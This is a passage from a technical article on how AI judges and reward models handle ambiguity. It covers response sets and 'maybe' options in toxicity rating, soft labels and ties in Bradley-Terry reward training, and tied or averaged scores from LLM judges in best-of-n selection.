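| Choose "toxic" when they accept both | 20% | n/a | 80% |
| Forced-choice votes for "toxic" | 32% | 32% | 53% |
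| "Toxic" in the response set | 60% | 32% | 60% |

Judge A reproduces the human votes exactly. Judge B has the same response sets as the raters but tends to choose the opposite answer when a comment is arguable, so its majority answer is "toxic" and theirs is "not toxic". A therefore scores better on any comparison of votes. But if the developer wants to block comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, this comment should be blocked according to the human response sets, and only B would block it.

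The same mismatch distorts estimates of prevalence, the share of outputs with some property. If 30 of a chatbot's 100 outputs resemble this comment and the other 70 are plainly harmless, the rate of toxic outputs is 30% according to the human response sets. Judge B would report the same rate, but Judge A would report zero.

Real models do handle the same uncertainty differently. When Guerdan and colleagues asked AI judges whether news summaries were fluent, the judges' estimated β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. One vote-based measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first on that task, but the model's estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by 0.28 more than that of the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, even assuming that people's votes matched their response sets exactly. On another task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the top judge by Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement,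 did have the most accurate prevalence estimate.

### The Civil Comments experiment

The first version of the study includes a test on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. Guerdan and colleagues sampled 200 comments, 40 each from those that 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of raters had called toxic. Five commercial models rated them under both instructions. The human raters had only made forced choices, so nobody knew their response sets. The researchers reconstructed them by assuming values of β from 0 to 0.4.

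They then measured decision consistency, the share of comments on which a judge's response sets and the reconstructed human ones led to the same decision to block or allow. These are the results for three of the judges:

| Assumed human β | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
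| Mistral Small | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The conventional measure for choosing a judge is hit rate, or how often its majority answer matches the human majority. Hit rate depends only on votes, so Sonnet ranked first at every value of β. Sonnet was the best of the five judges up to β = 0.2, but at β = 0.3 its consistency was 34.5% lower than Mistral Small's. Mistral Large ranked first by Cohen's κ but was never the best judge.

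The opposite mistake would be worse. If people's votes reflect everything they consider reasonable (β = 0), choosing Mistral Small over Sonnet would lower consistency from 0.61 to 0.06.

Mistral Small did well at high β because nearly every comment in the sample then counts as one to block, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored about as well. Raising β can only add to the comments that the human response sets would block. Mistral Small matched every human decision at β = 0.4 but only 6% of them at β = 0, so it must have blocked about 94% of the sample or more. By the same reasoning, Sonnet blocked roughly 40%.

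The case for Mistral Small therefore depends on a value of β that nobody measured. Guerdan and colleagues defend a β of 0.3 by pointing to the values for the two judges they describe as closest to the human ratings, 0.32 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small. But the other three judges had values of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.11. How models behave is also weak evidence of how people do, especially in an argument that people and models resolve ambiguity differently. A better reason to expect β to be above zero is that the analysis groups "unsure" with "not toxic", and some of the unsure raters would presumably have accepted "toxic" as well.

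With a cutoff of 50%, raising β from 0 to just 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. For example, a comment with 48% of votes for "toxic" rises to 0.48 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.506, just above the cutoff. The sample probably exaggerates this effect because it consists of disputed comments, many of them close to the cutoff, while most comments on a real site would be clearer.

The later version of the study covers 11 tasks and eight models. On toxicity, Sonnet again came first by forced-choice votes but did 30% worse than Mistral Small, which the votes had ranked second from last. The final version by Guerdan and colleagues adds a ninth model and puts the largest gap at 31%. Both gaps are worst cases. Across all the tasks, measures that used a single majority label chose poor judges even when β was small. The best measure that compared full vote distributions did nearly as well as comparing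 response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers recommend such a measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, when only votes are available, but the main text and an appendix differ on which direction works better.

These models are all old, so the rankings have little practical use. Forced choice would also lose information with newer judges, and how much that matters depends on how differently they and people choose when more than one answer is reasonable.

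### Assumptions behind the correction

Developers often already have many forced-choice ratings. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small sample, estimating how they relate, and using that estimate to correct the remaining forced-choice ratings. In their tests, 100 to 200 paired ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as if the true relationship were known. However, no human response sets existed, so the pairs came from the researchers' own reconstruction, which used the same β for every item in a task. The tests therefore support using a small sample if β is constant, but they didn't check whether it is constant for real raters.

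Suppose β averages 0.3 but is 0.1 for personal insults and 0.5 for slang that some groups use affectionately. If 30% of raters call a comment toxic, correcting with the average β gives 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51, and a filter with a 50% cutoff blocks it. The correct figure is 0.37 if the comment is an insult and 0.65 if it is slang, so the filter would be wrong to block the insult. Estimating β separately for different kinds of comment would help but requires more paired ratings.

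The model also assumes that raters with the same response set for an item are equally likely to choose each option. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold. A professional moderator might vote "toxic" when in doubt, while a crowdworker might vote "not toxic". If the paired ratings come from moderators and the original labels from crowdworkers, the correction will be wrong even if each group is perfectly consistent.

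The reconstruction of human response sets from real votes doesn't account for rater error, but Guerdan and colleagues varied it in simulations with 50 artificial judges. Errors that leaned towards one answer distorted estimated prevalence, while errors that favoured neither had little effect. Comparing response sets still ranked the judges consistently when errors were large. The researchers attribute this consistency partly to the setup, in which the judges' departures from the human ratings were random and unrelated to the raters' errors. A real judge trained on human labels could learn the raters' errors and appear better for repeating them.

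*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) documents how inconsistent AI judges' scores are when they grade the same material again. Guerdan and colleagues ran each judge ten times per item and used the spread of its answers to estimate its response sets. This method cannot distinguish a judgment that several answers are reasonable from random variation. Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate for filtering comments. If a judge includes "toxic" in half of its runs over the long term, the estimate from ten runs has a standard error of 0.16, so the comment can easily fall on either side of a nearby cutoff.

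### Response sets, "maybe" and tie-breaking rules

Guerdan and colleagues expect response sets to require more thought from raters and therefore cost more, but they did not measure the difference. Collins and colleagues' timings for images suggest that naming up to two plausible categories takes about seven times as long as a forced choice. Their form had ten categories, so a toxicity question would probably take less time.

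The number of possible response sets also grows quickly with the number of answers. Two answers allow three sets, three allow seven, and a five-point scale allows 31. The summary ratings in the study used a five-point scale and had only eight ratings per item, so the researchers reduced them to two categories, with 4 and 5 counting as positive. This kept the response sets manageable but lost the finer distinctions on the scale. A developer also can't save money by collecting only one response set per comment, because in simulations, decisions based on a single rater differed from those of the whole population on 25% to 35% of items.

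For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option can collect the same information as a response set with one click, provided the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. The three options then correspond to the three possible response sets. Guerdan and colleagues recommend including "maybe" wherever possible, or "tie" for comparisons. They did not test this on human raters, so it is unknown whether people would use "maybe" as instructed.

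The definition matters because raters can easily use "maybe" to mean "don't know". A rater who has never heard the word "Cheesehead" lacks information that another rater could supply, while a rater who knows both meanings has correctly identified an ambiguity. If both choose "maybe", the next layer can't determine which comments to escalate. Separate options would distinguish the two cases. Tired raters may also choose "maybe" because it is easy, which is the satisficing that worries survey researchers. With three or more answers, a list of checkboxes is simpler than a separate option for every combination.

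A tie-breaking rule takes even less effort. If the instructions tell raters to answer "toxic" whenever both answers are reasonable, the share of "toxic" votes equals the share of raters who accept "toxic", which is 60% in the example. That is enough for a toxicity filter. But the rule builds one policy into the labels, so later users can't work out how many people would accept "not toxic". They could get that number from "maybe" votes or response sets.

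### Choosing the cutoff

A filter has to either block a comment or allow it, so somebody must decide what percentage of people need to find a comment toxic before the filter blocks it. A children's website might set the cutoff at 30% and a political forum at 70%. The website would then block the example comment, which 60% of people found toxic, and the forum would allow it.

The developer also has to decide which answer the cutoff applies to. In the example, 60% of raters accept "toxic", 75% accept "not toxic", and 35% accept both. With a cutoff of 50%, a filter that blocks any comment that at least half of raters accept as "toxic" would block this one, but a filter that allows any comment that at least half accept as "not toxic" would allow it.

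The 60% here is the share of people who reasonably find the comment toxic. Chow's rule can't decide this case because it requires the probability that a verdict is right. The developer therefore has to weigh the harm of showing those people the comment against the harm of withholding it from everyone else.

Guerdan and colleagues average their results over a range of cutoffs because they assume whoever selects the judge does not know how others will use it. A judge that does well on average can still be a poor choice at a given cutoff. A developer who knows the cutoff can collect human response sets for a sample of comments and pick the judge whose decisions at that cutoff best match them.

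## Training reward models on degrees of preference

A reward model has to give every answer a score, and reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are. Yet most training data record only which of two answers a rater preferred, even when the annotation form asked by how much. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team asked annotators for four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and discarded comparisons rated in the bottom two. The 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was also trained only on which answer was preferred.

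### The Bradley-Terry loss with a label of 0.75

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, d = r(A) − r(B):

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

A gap of 0 between two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, so a score means little without another to compare it with.

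Reward models train on the same cross-entropy loss as image classifiers, with a label y of 1 if the rater preferred A and 0 if they preferred B. Soft labels work here too. A developer can use 0.5 for a tie, as *PrefMoE* (2026) does, or 0.75 for "A is slightly better". The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is p − y, and training moves the gap in the opposite direction. Suppose the model currently puts A ahead by 2, so that p is 0.881:

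| Label | Loss | Gradient | Effect on the gap | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A is better) | 0.13 | −0.119 | Widens | None, since wider is always better |
| 0.75 (slightly better) | 0.63 | +0.131 | Narrows | 1.10 |
| 0.5 (tie) | 1.13 | +0.381 | Narrows | 0 |

Training on a soft label y therefore moves the gap between the two responses' reward scores toward ln(y / (1 − y)), while training on a label of 1 keeps widening the gap without limit, though the push weakens as the gap grows.

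### When near-ties become clear wins

Recording near-ties as wins can make the reward gap between two responses too large or too small, depending on how raters choose. If every rater finds response A slightly better, their votes are unanimous, and with enough training the reward model could score a small improvement in tone as highly as the removal of a dangerous error.

If raters instead see no difference and pick at random, the gap comes out too small. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model from 1967 that treats a tie as a third outcome. It has an extra parameter θ, which controls how readily raters call a tie:

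P(A preferred) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to the original. At θ = 5, raters call two equally good answers a tie two thirds of the time.

Suppose θ is 5 and the true gap is 2. Raters then prefer A 59.6% of the time, prefer B 2.6% of the time and otherwise see a tie. If they have to choose and they split the ties evenly, A wins 78.5% of the votes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes learns a gap of ln(0.785 / 0.215), or 1.30. Larger true gaps still produce larger learned gaps, so the shrinkage does not change which answer ranks higher.

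The even split is an assumption. Raters with faint leanings, like Peirce and Jastrow's subjects, would shrink the gap less.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also tested a correction based on their formula in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On a model with 160 million parameters, the correction raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3%, barely above chance, to 60.4%. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 56% and 54% of the comparisons where they picked a winner. The researchers had no human-labelled data with ties, so in a further experiment they asked language models to label the ties.

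### Finer labels as less noisy labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues keep the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and change only the labels. They treat a label as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer A. Their one assumption, marginal unbiasedness, is that the labels for a pair average out to that share on any scale:

E[Z | x, A, B] = P(A preferred to B | x)

Here Z is the label and x is the prompt. Individual raters can be far off as long as their errors cancel. The researchers compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

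Suppose 70% of people prefer A. Each of these scales can produce labels that average 0.7, but with different amounts of noise:

| Scale | Labels for this pair | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 in 70% of cases, 0 in 30% | 0.21 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 in 40%, 0.5 in 60% | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 in 67%, 0.5 in 33% | 0.02 |
| Exact share ("oracle") | Always 0.7 | 0 |

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss depends only on the average label. All four scales would therefore lead to the same reward model given unlimited data. When data is limited, a model can fit the noise in its labels, and finer labels contain less noise.

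The formal version of this argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit pure noise. A binary label is equivalent to a finer label with randomness added. For example, a label of 0.8 becomes binary if a random draw turns it into 1 with probability 0.8 and into 0 otherwise. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never increases the complexity. Lower complexity tightens a standard upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, but a tighter limit does not prove that a particular model will improve.

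Real raters can easily violate the assumption. If everyone finds A slightly better, forced votes average 1, while labels on a five-level scale average 0.75 or 0.8. At most one of these averages can equal the share of people who prefer A. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This gives the label a precise meaning but requires annotators to predict other people's votes, and the researchers did not test it with annotators.

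### Binary, three-level and five-level labels compared

For their main experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues needed the true share for every pair, so they simulated it. They used a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model to score the answers in a public dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. The resulting probabilities were mostly close to 1, so the researchers scaled them down until the most common values were about 0.6 to 0.7, to make them look more like human preferences. They then drew labels on each scale from these probabilities and trained two small models, with five runs per condition.

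The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset (inside) and on RewardBench (outside):

| Labels | Llama 1B, inside | Llama 1B, outside | Gemma 2B, inside | Gemma 2B, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five-level | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three-level | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

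Inside the training distribution, the differences are about as small as the variation between runs. Outside it, binary labels score around five percentage points below the oracle, and adding a tie option closes most of that gap. Going from three levels to five adds 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. The benefit also depends on the loss function. With hinge loss, the oracle's lead over binary labels outside the distribution was only 2.2 points for Llama.

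These results test the statistical argument under ideal conditions. The simulated labels were designed to be unbiased, and no person had to decide what "slightly better" means. The binary labels were also very noisy. When the large reward model gave one answer a 0.65 probability of being preferred, 35% of the binary labels favored the other answer. If real raters agree more than that, finer labels have less noise to remove.

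A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of comparisons at 32,768. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Share of ties | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 75.5% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 83.2% | 84.9% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |

Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that training on some ties helps. RewardBench scores showed no steady trend as ties replaced up to 75% of the clear wins, although in-distribution accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Even replacing 75% did little harm, which is notable because many developers discard ties.

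Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the gaps. Without them, Gemma's cross-entropy against the oracle probabilities was 6.48, even though it ranked over 93% of held-out pairs correctly. With 25% ties, the cross-entropy fell to 0.60. Training only on clear wins had stretched the gaps far beyond what the preferences justified, which would also make a small gap an unreliable trigger for escalation. Training only on ties removed the gaps, and the cross-entropy was 0.693 (ln 2), the same as giving every pair a probability of 50%.

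### Clamped probabilities in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (2022) had already used soft labels from an AI model. Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback by giving a feedback model two responses and one of 16 written principles, and asking it which response was less harmful. The researchers then trained a reward model on the probabilities the feedback model assigned to "(A)" and "(B)", instead of only on its choice. They report much better results with these soft labels than with labels of 0 and 1, and suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

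The approach failed when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering. The model usually named the better response in its reasoning, so the probabilities for its final answer were close to 0 or 1 and no longer well calibrated. They therefore carried little more information than the verdict itself. The researchers could have recovered some of the uncertainty by sampling several chains of reasoning per label, but they clamped the probabilities instead. Limiting them to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and they settled on 40% to 60%, which helped more. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

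Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.99 has a target gap of 4.6, and a label of 0.6 has one of 0.41. But clamping does not restore the uncertainty about individual pairs. If nearly every raw probability is above 0.6 or below 0.4, nearly every clamped label is exactly 0.6 or 0.4, whether the choice was obvious or close. The improvement probably came from making the reward model less confident on all pairs, much as equal probabilities for every category improved calibration in Collins and colleagues' image experiment. The paper gives no figures comparing the clamping ranges.

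### Learning the thresholds instead of setting them

With human grades, somebody has to choose the numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, review three common methods, which treat "slightly better" in different ways. At a gap of 2, they have these effects:

| Method | Treatment of "slightly better" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Subtract 1 from the gap before computing the loss | −0.27 |
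| Scaled loss | Multiply the loss by 1, compared with 3 for "significantly better" | −0.12 |
| Soft label | Use a label of 0.75 | +0.13 |

Only the soft label narrows the gap. The other two methods keep widening it, however weak the preference.

Afsharrad and colleagues object to all three because none includes a model of how people assign grades. The numbers are therefore arbitrary: no theory explains why a strong preference should count three times as much as a weak one, and developers have to retune the values whenever the scale changes.

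Their alternative is ordinal regression, which divides the range of possible gaps into intervals, one per grade, and learns the boundaries along with the scores. Suppose the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 on A's side and -0.5, -1.5 and -3 on B's. At a gap of 2, the model gives "A is significantly better" a probability of 27%, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and "about the same" 11%, which leaves about 8% for grades that favor B. If raters keep answering "slightly better", training can narrow the gap, move the boundaries, or both. They also penalise large boundaries. Otherwise, once the model has every training pair in the right interval, it could keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores and boundaries by the same factor.

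They trained three models, Llama, Mistral and Zephyr, on two sets of human comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Averaging accuracy over the six combinations gives these results, with the strongest version of ordinal regression in the first row:

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned boundaries | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |

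The gains are uneven, and at least one older method did better in five of the 12 individual tests. Soft labels came last on both benchmarks, where researchers chose the numbers to attach to human grades. This is a useful check on the simulated results of Liu, Pan and colleagues, in which soft labels helped but the numbers were correct by construction.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their method with plain Bradley-Terry training on one Llama model. Errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and the average margin by which the model preferred the wrong answer fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is more convincing because the margin depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would cut the average margin by 90% without changing any rankings, and the method's penalty on boundaries keeps scores small.

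Predicting the grade itself remained difficult. On 448 held-out comparisons, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The older models, with boundaries fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

### Whether raters mean the same thing by "slightly better"

Every method so far gives all raters' grades the same meaning. Suppose one rater answers "slightly better" when 60% of people would agree, and another only when 90% would. Labeling both grades 0.75 sets a target gap of 1.10 for each, but the right targets are 0.41 and 2.20. These errors may cancel if both raters see a similar mix of answers. If the first rater grades code and the second grades poetry, the reward model learns gaps that are too wide for code and too narrow for poetry. The language models that marked ties for Liu, Ge and Zhu also differed widely. Given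 the same question and the same dataset of over 160,000 comparisons, Llama found 847 ties and Qwen found 3,553.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well their method tolerates misused grades by shifting labels one level up or down. Even when they shifted every label, the average RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. But each shift went up or down at random, so the errors largely cancelled, unlike those of a rater who is always too generous. A one-level shift also cannot reverse a preference; at most, it turns a slight one into a tie. When they replaced half of the labels with random ones, the average fell to 75.7%.

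Grades of preference carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared 75 pairs of responses twice. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs they had first graded "much better" and 58.6% of those they had graded "slightly better". A five-level scale would suggest labels of 1 and 0.75 respectively, well above both figures, although the lower figure comes from only 29 comparisons. The researchers left the slight preferences out of their tests.

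Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found far more agreement in HelpSteer3. When all the other annotators favored the same answer, the held-out annotator also favored it 96.4% of the time for weak preferences and every time for stronger ones. Leaving out pairs on which the other annotators disagreed inflates these figures, but the contrast with 58.6% suggests that no single number for "slightly better" will suit every dataset. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger grades are more reproducible, but that this does not mean the grades are equally spaced or calibrated as probabilities.

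They also point out that agreement depends on how noisy judgments are for a given prompt. If the noise doubles, a gap of 2 produces the same 73% preference as a gap of 1 did before. A soft label of 0.73 could therefore mean either a small, reliable difference or a large one that raters find hard to judge.

Comparing grades only within the same rater avoids assuming a shared scale. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give wider gaps to pairs on which a rater reported a clear preference than to pairs on which the same rater reported a slight one. On a dataset with 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per pair, this scored 0.6 points higher on RewardBench 2 than ordinary Bradley-Terry training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ranking pairs by how far the four annotators agreed added 3.0 points and matched the ordinary method's final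 score with about 30% fewer pairs. Agreement between raters was thus a better guide to the strength of a preference than the raters' own grades, though only developers who can afford several annotations per pair can use it.

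## Fine scores, averaged scores and forced comparisons from AI judges

A developer who has no preference data can prompt an AI judge to score each answer. Even on a scale from 0 to 100, judges use few of the available scores and often give competing answers the same one.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested AI judges' scores in best-of-n selection, where a system generates several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had three answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger version. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and quality scores supplied with the data served as the reference.

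GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores. It gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 66.5% of the time, while the reference scores tied 16.1% of the time.

### Ties as hidden abstentions

When a judge gives two answers the same score, it implicitly abstains from choosing between them. Two scores of 85 could mean the answers are equally good or the judge missed the difference. The selection step then picks one at random, and the result looks like the judge's choice. If the judge had explicitly abstained, the pipeline could have escalated the pair.

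GPT-5's coverage of these comparisons was therefore 33.5%. When neither its scores nor the reference scores were tied, both favoured the same answer 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as half right lowers its agreement with the reference to 55.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. The judge therefore almost never picked a single winner, and could help mainly by scoring weaker answers lower, which kept them out of the random tie-break.

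Checking a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset is common, but it can miss this problem. GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many developers would accept. But most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. A judge can get such a correlation by recognising that one prompt drew four poor answers and another drew four good ones, which doesn't help it choose among the answers to a single prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the similar answers.

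Rescaling can't break ties, because equal scores stay equal. When Landesberg let the correction depend on answer length as well as score, this broke some ties, and five judges captured 2.6 percentage points more of the possible gain on average. But their agreement with the reference on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points, because length was a poor guide to quality.

### Recovery: the share of the possible gain

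Landesberg's main measure is recovery, which compares the judge's choices with random ones and with the best possible ones:

recovery = (judge − random) / (best − random)

Each term is the average reference quality of the selected answers. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so a perfect judge could gain 0.1575. Recovery depends on which answers share the judge's top score:

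| Answers with the top score | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.743 | 0% |
| All but the worst | 0.763 | 13% |
| The best two | 0.800 | 37% |
| Only the best | 0.900 | 100% |
| Only the second best | 0.700 | −27% |

The last row shows that a wrong choice can be worse than a tie.

In the main experiment, GPT-5 had a recovery of 21.0% and selected the best answer 31.6% of the time. The problem may be worse when all the answers come from one model, as they often do in practice. In a pilot of that kind, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 2.2%, though the pilot had only 24 prompts.

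### Asking which answer is better

Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers at once and asked which was better. The prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable", so this was close to a forced choice. The table compares the two methods on the same 7,000 pairs:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, excluding ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
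| Agreement, counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The most informative pairs are the 3,662 on which GPT-5's scores tied but the reference favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it picked a winner for 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest. Its scores were right on 75.2% of the pairs they did separate, so the tied pairs were not simply too hard for it to judge. As with Peirce and Jastrow's subjects, pressing GPT-5 to choose brought out information that was missing from its scores. Ties in those scores were settled by a random draw, so any comparison that beat chance was an improvement.

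The 7,000 pairs included 500 that compared an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, which inflates the results. If GPT-5 got all 500 right, its agreement on the other 6,500 would still be about 79%. Recovery would probably fall further, because those 500 pairs have the largest gaps in quality.

### Choosing among four answers

The advantage was less general when the judge had to choose among four answers. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons gave a recovery of 51.3%, against 20.7% for separate scores. But hardly any of those prompts had comparisons for all six possible pairs. Landesberg therefore ran a stricter test in which the judge compared every pair, and also simulated using only four of the six comparisons:

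| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Separate scores had higher recovery for both judges and used less than half as many tokens as the full set of comparisons. Comparisons may have had lower recovery because the best of four answers must be compared with three others, and the judge can make an error each time. If the best answer wins each comparison with a probability of 0.785, independently of the others, it wins all three only 48% of the time. It can still come first with two wins, depending on the results of the other comparisons.

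These samples are small. GPT-5's scores did far better here than in the main experiment (79.8% against 21.0%), so the prompts or reference labels must have differed a lot. The test is weak evidence that scores are generally better, but it is a good reason to try comparisons on the selection task itself before paying for them.

Ties also explain only part of the difference in recovery between judges. Landesberg tested five judges on the same 500 prompts. Four of them gave tied scores on 55% to 61% of pairs, yet their recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

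### Averaging the possible scores

As the number of answers grows, comparing every pair takes many more judgments than scoring each answer. Ten answers need 45 comparisons but only ten scores. A developer can instead keep the scores and get more information from each one.

Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Judges usually return the likeliest one, the mode. The alternative is the mean, which multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to three answers:

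| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| **Mode** | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| **Mean** | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

C ranks first by modal score, with A and B tied behind it. By mean score, A is ahead of B, and C comes last because the judge gave it a 55% chance of deserving only a 4 or 5.

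Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods using four judges and two sets of human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers separately on a scale from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, switching to the mean raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

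Nearly all of this gain came from ties. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and comparing its means gave the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, this adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. On the pairs where the modes differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Averaging also helps when a judge's preference depends on which answer comes first. Suppose it gives A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first, but 0.4 when A comes second. Rounding each probability to a vote produces a tie, while averaging them gives 0.65, which favors A. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

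Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested the mean alongside two other ways of getting a finer score. One asks the judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes". The other trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations. The table shows average accuracy over ten sets of paired answers, with random choices for tied 10-point ratings:

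| Judge | 10-point rating | Mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The mean improved three judges by four to six points but failed badly for the other two. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, did not follow the prompts that the mean and "yes" methods require. Qwen's token probabilities were misleading. When Qwen ranked 22 answers per prompt, its means correlated at −0.15 with a stronger model's ranking, compared with 0.40 for its ordinary ratings. A developer should therefore check the mean on labelled examples before relying on it. The probes worked for all three judges that Girrbach and colleagues tried them on, but probes need training data and access to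 the model's internals.

The mean helped separate answers but did little to improve the match with individual human and GPT-4 ratings. For Llama, the average correlation with those ratings was 0.60 using the mean and 0.61 using 10-point ratings.

The mean of an AI judge's scores, like an average of human ratings, leaves out some of the uncertainty, so a later layer that decides what to escalate would also need the spread of the scores. But the spread is a poor guide to disagreement among people. Wang and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between the spread of GPT-4o's scores and the spread of human judges' scores.

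### Reasoning before the score

Many developers ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score. This can remove much of the information that the mean uses. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reasoning reduced the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from 0.103 to 0.039. When judges scored answers and the researchers took the mean, skipping the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases.

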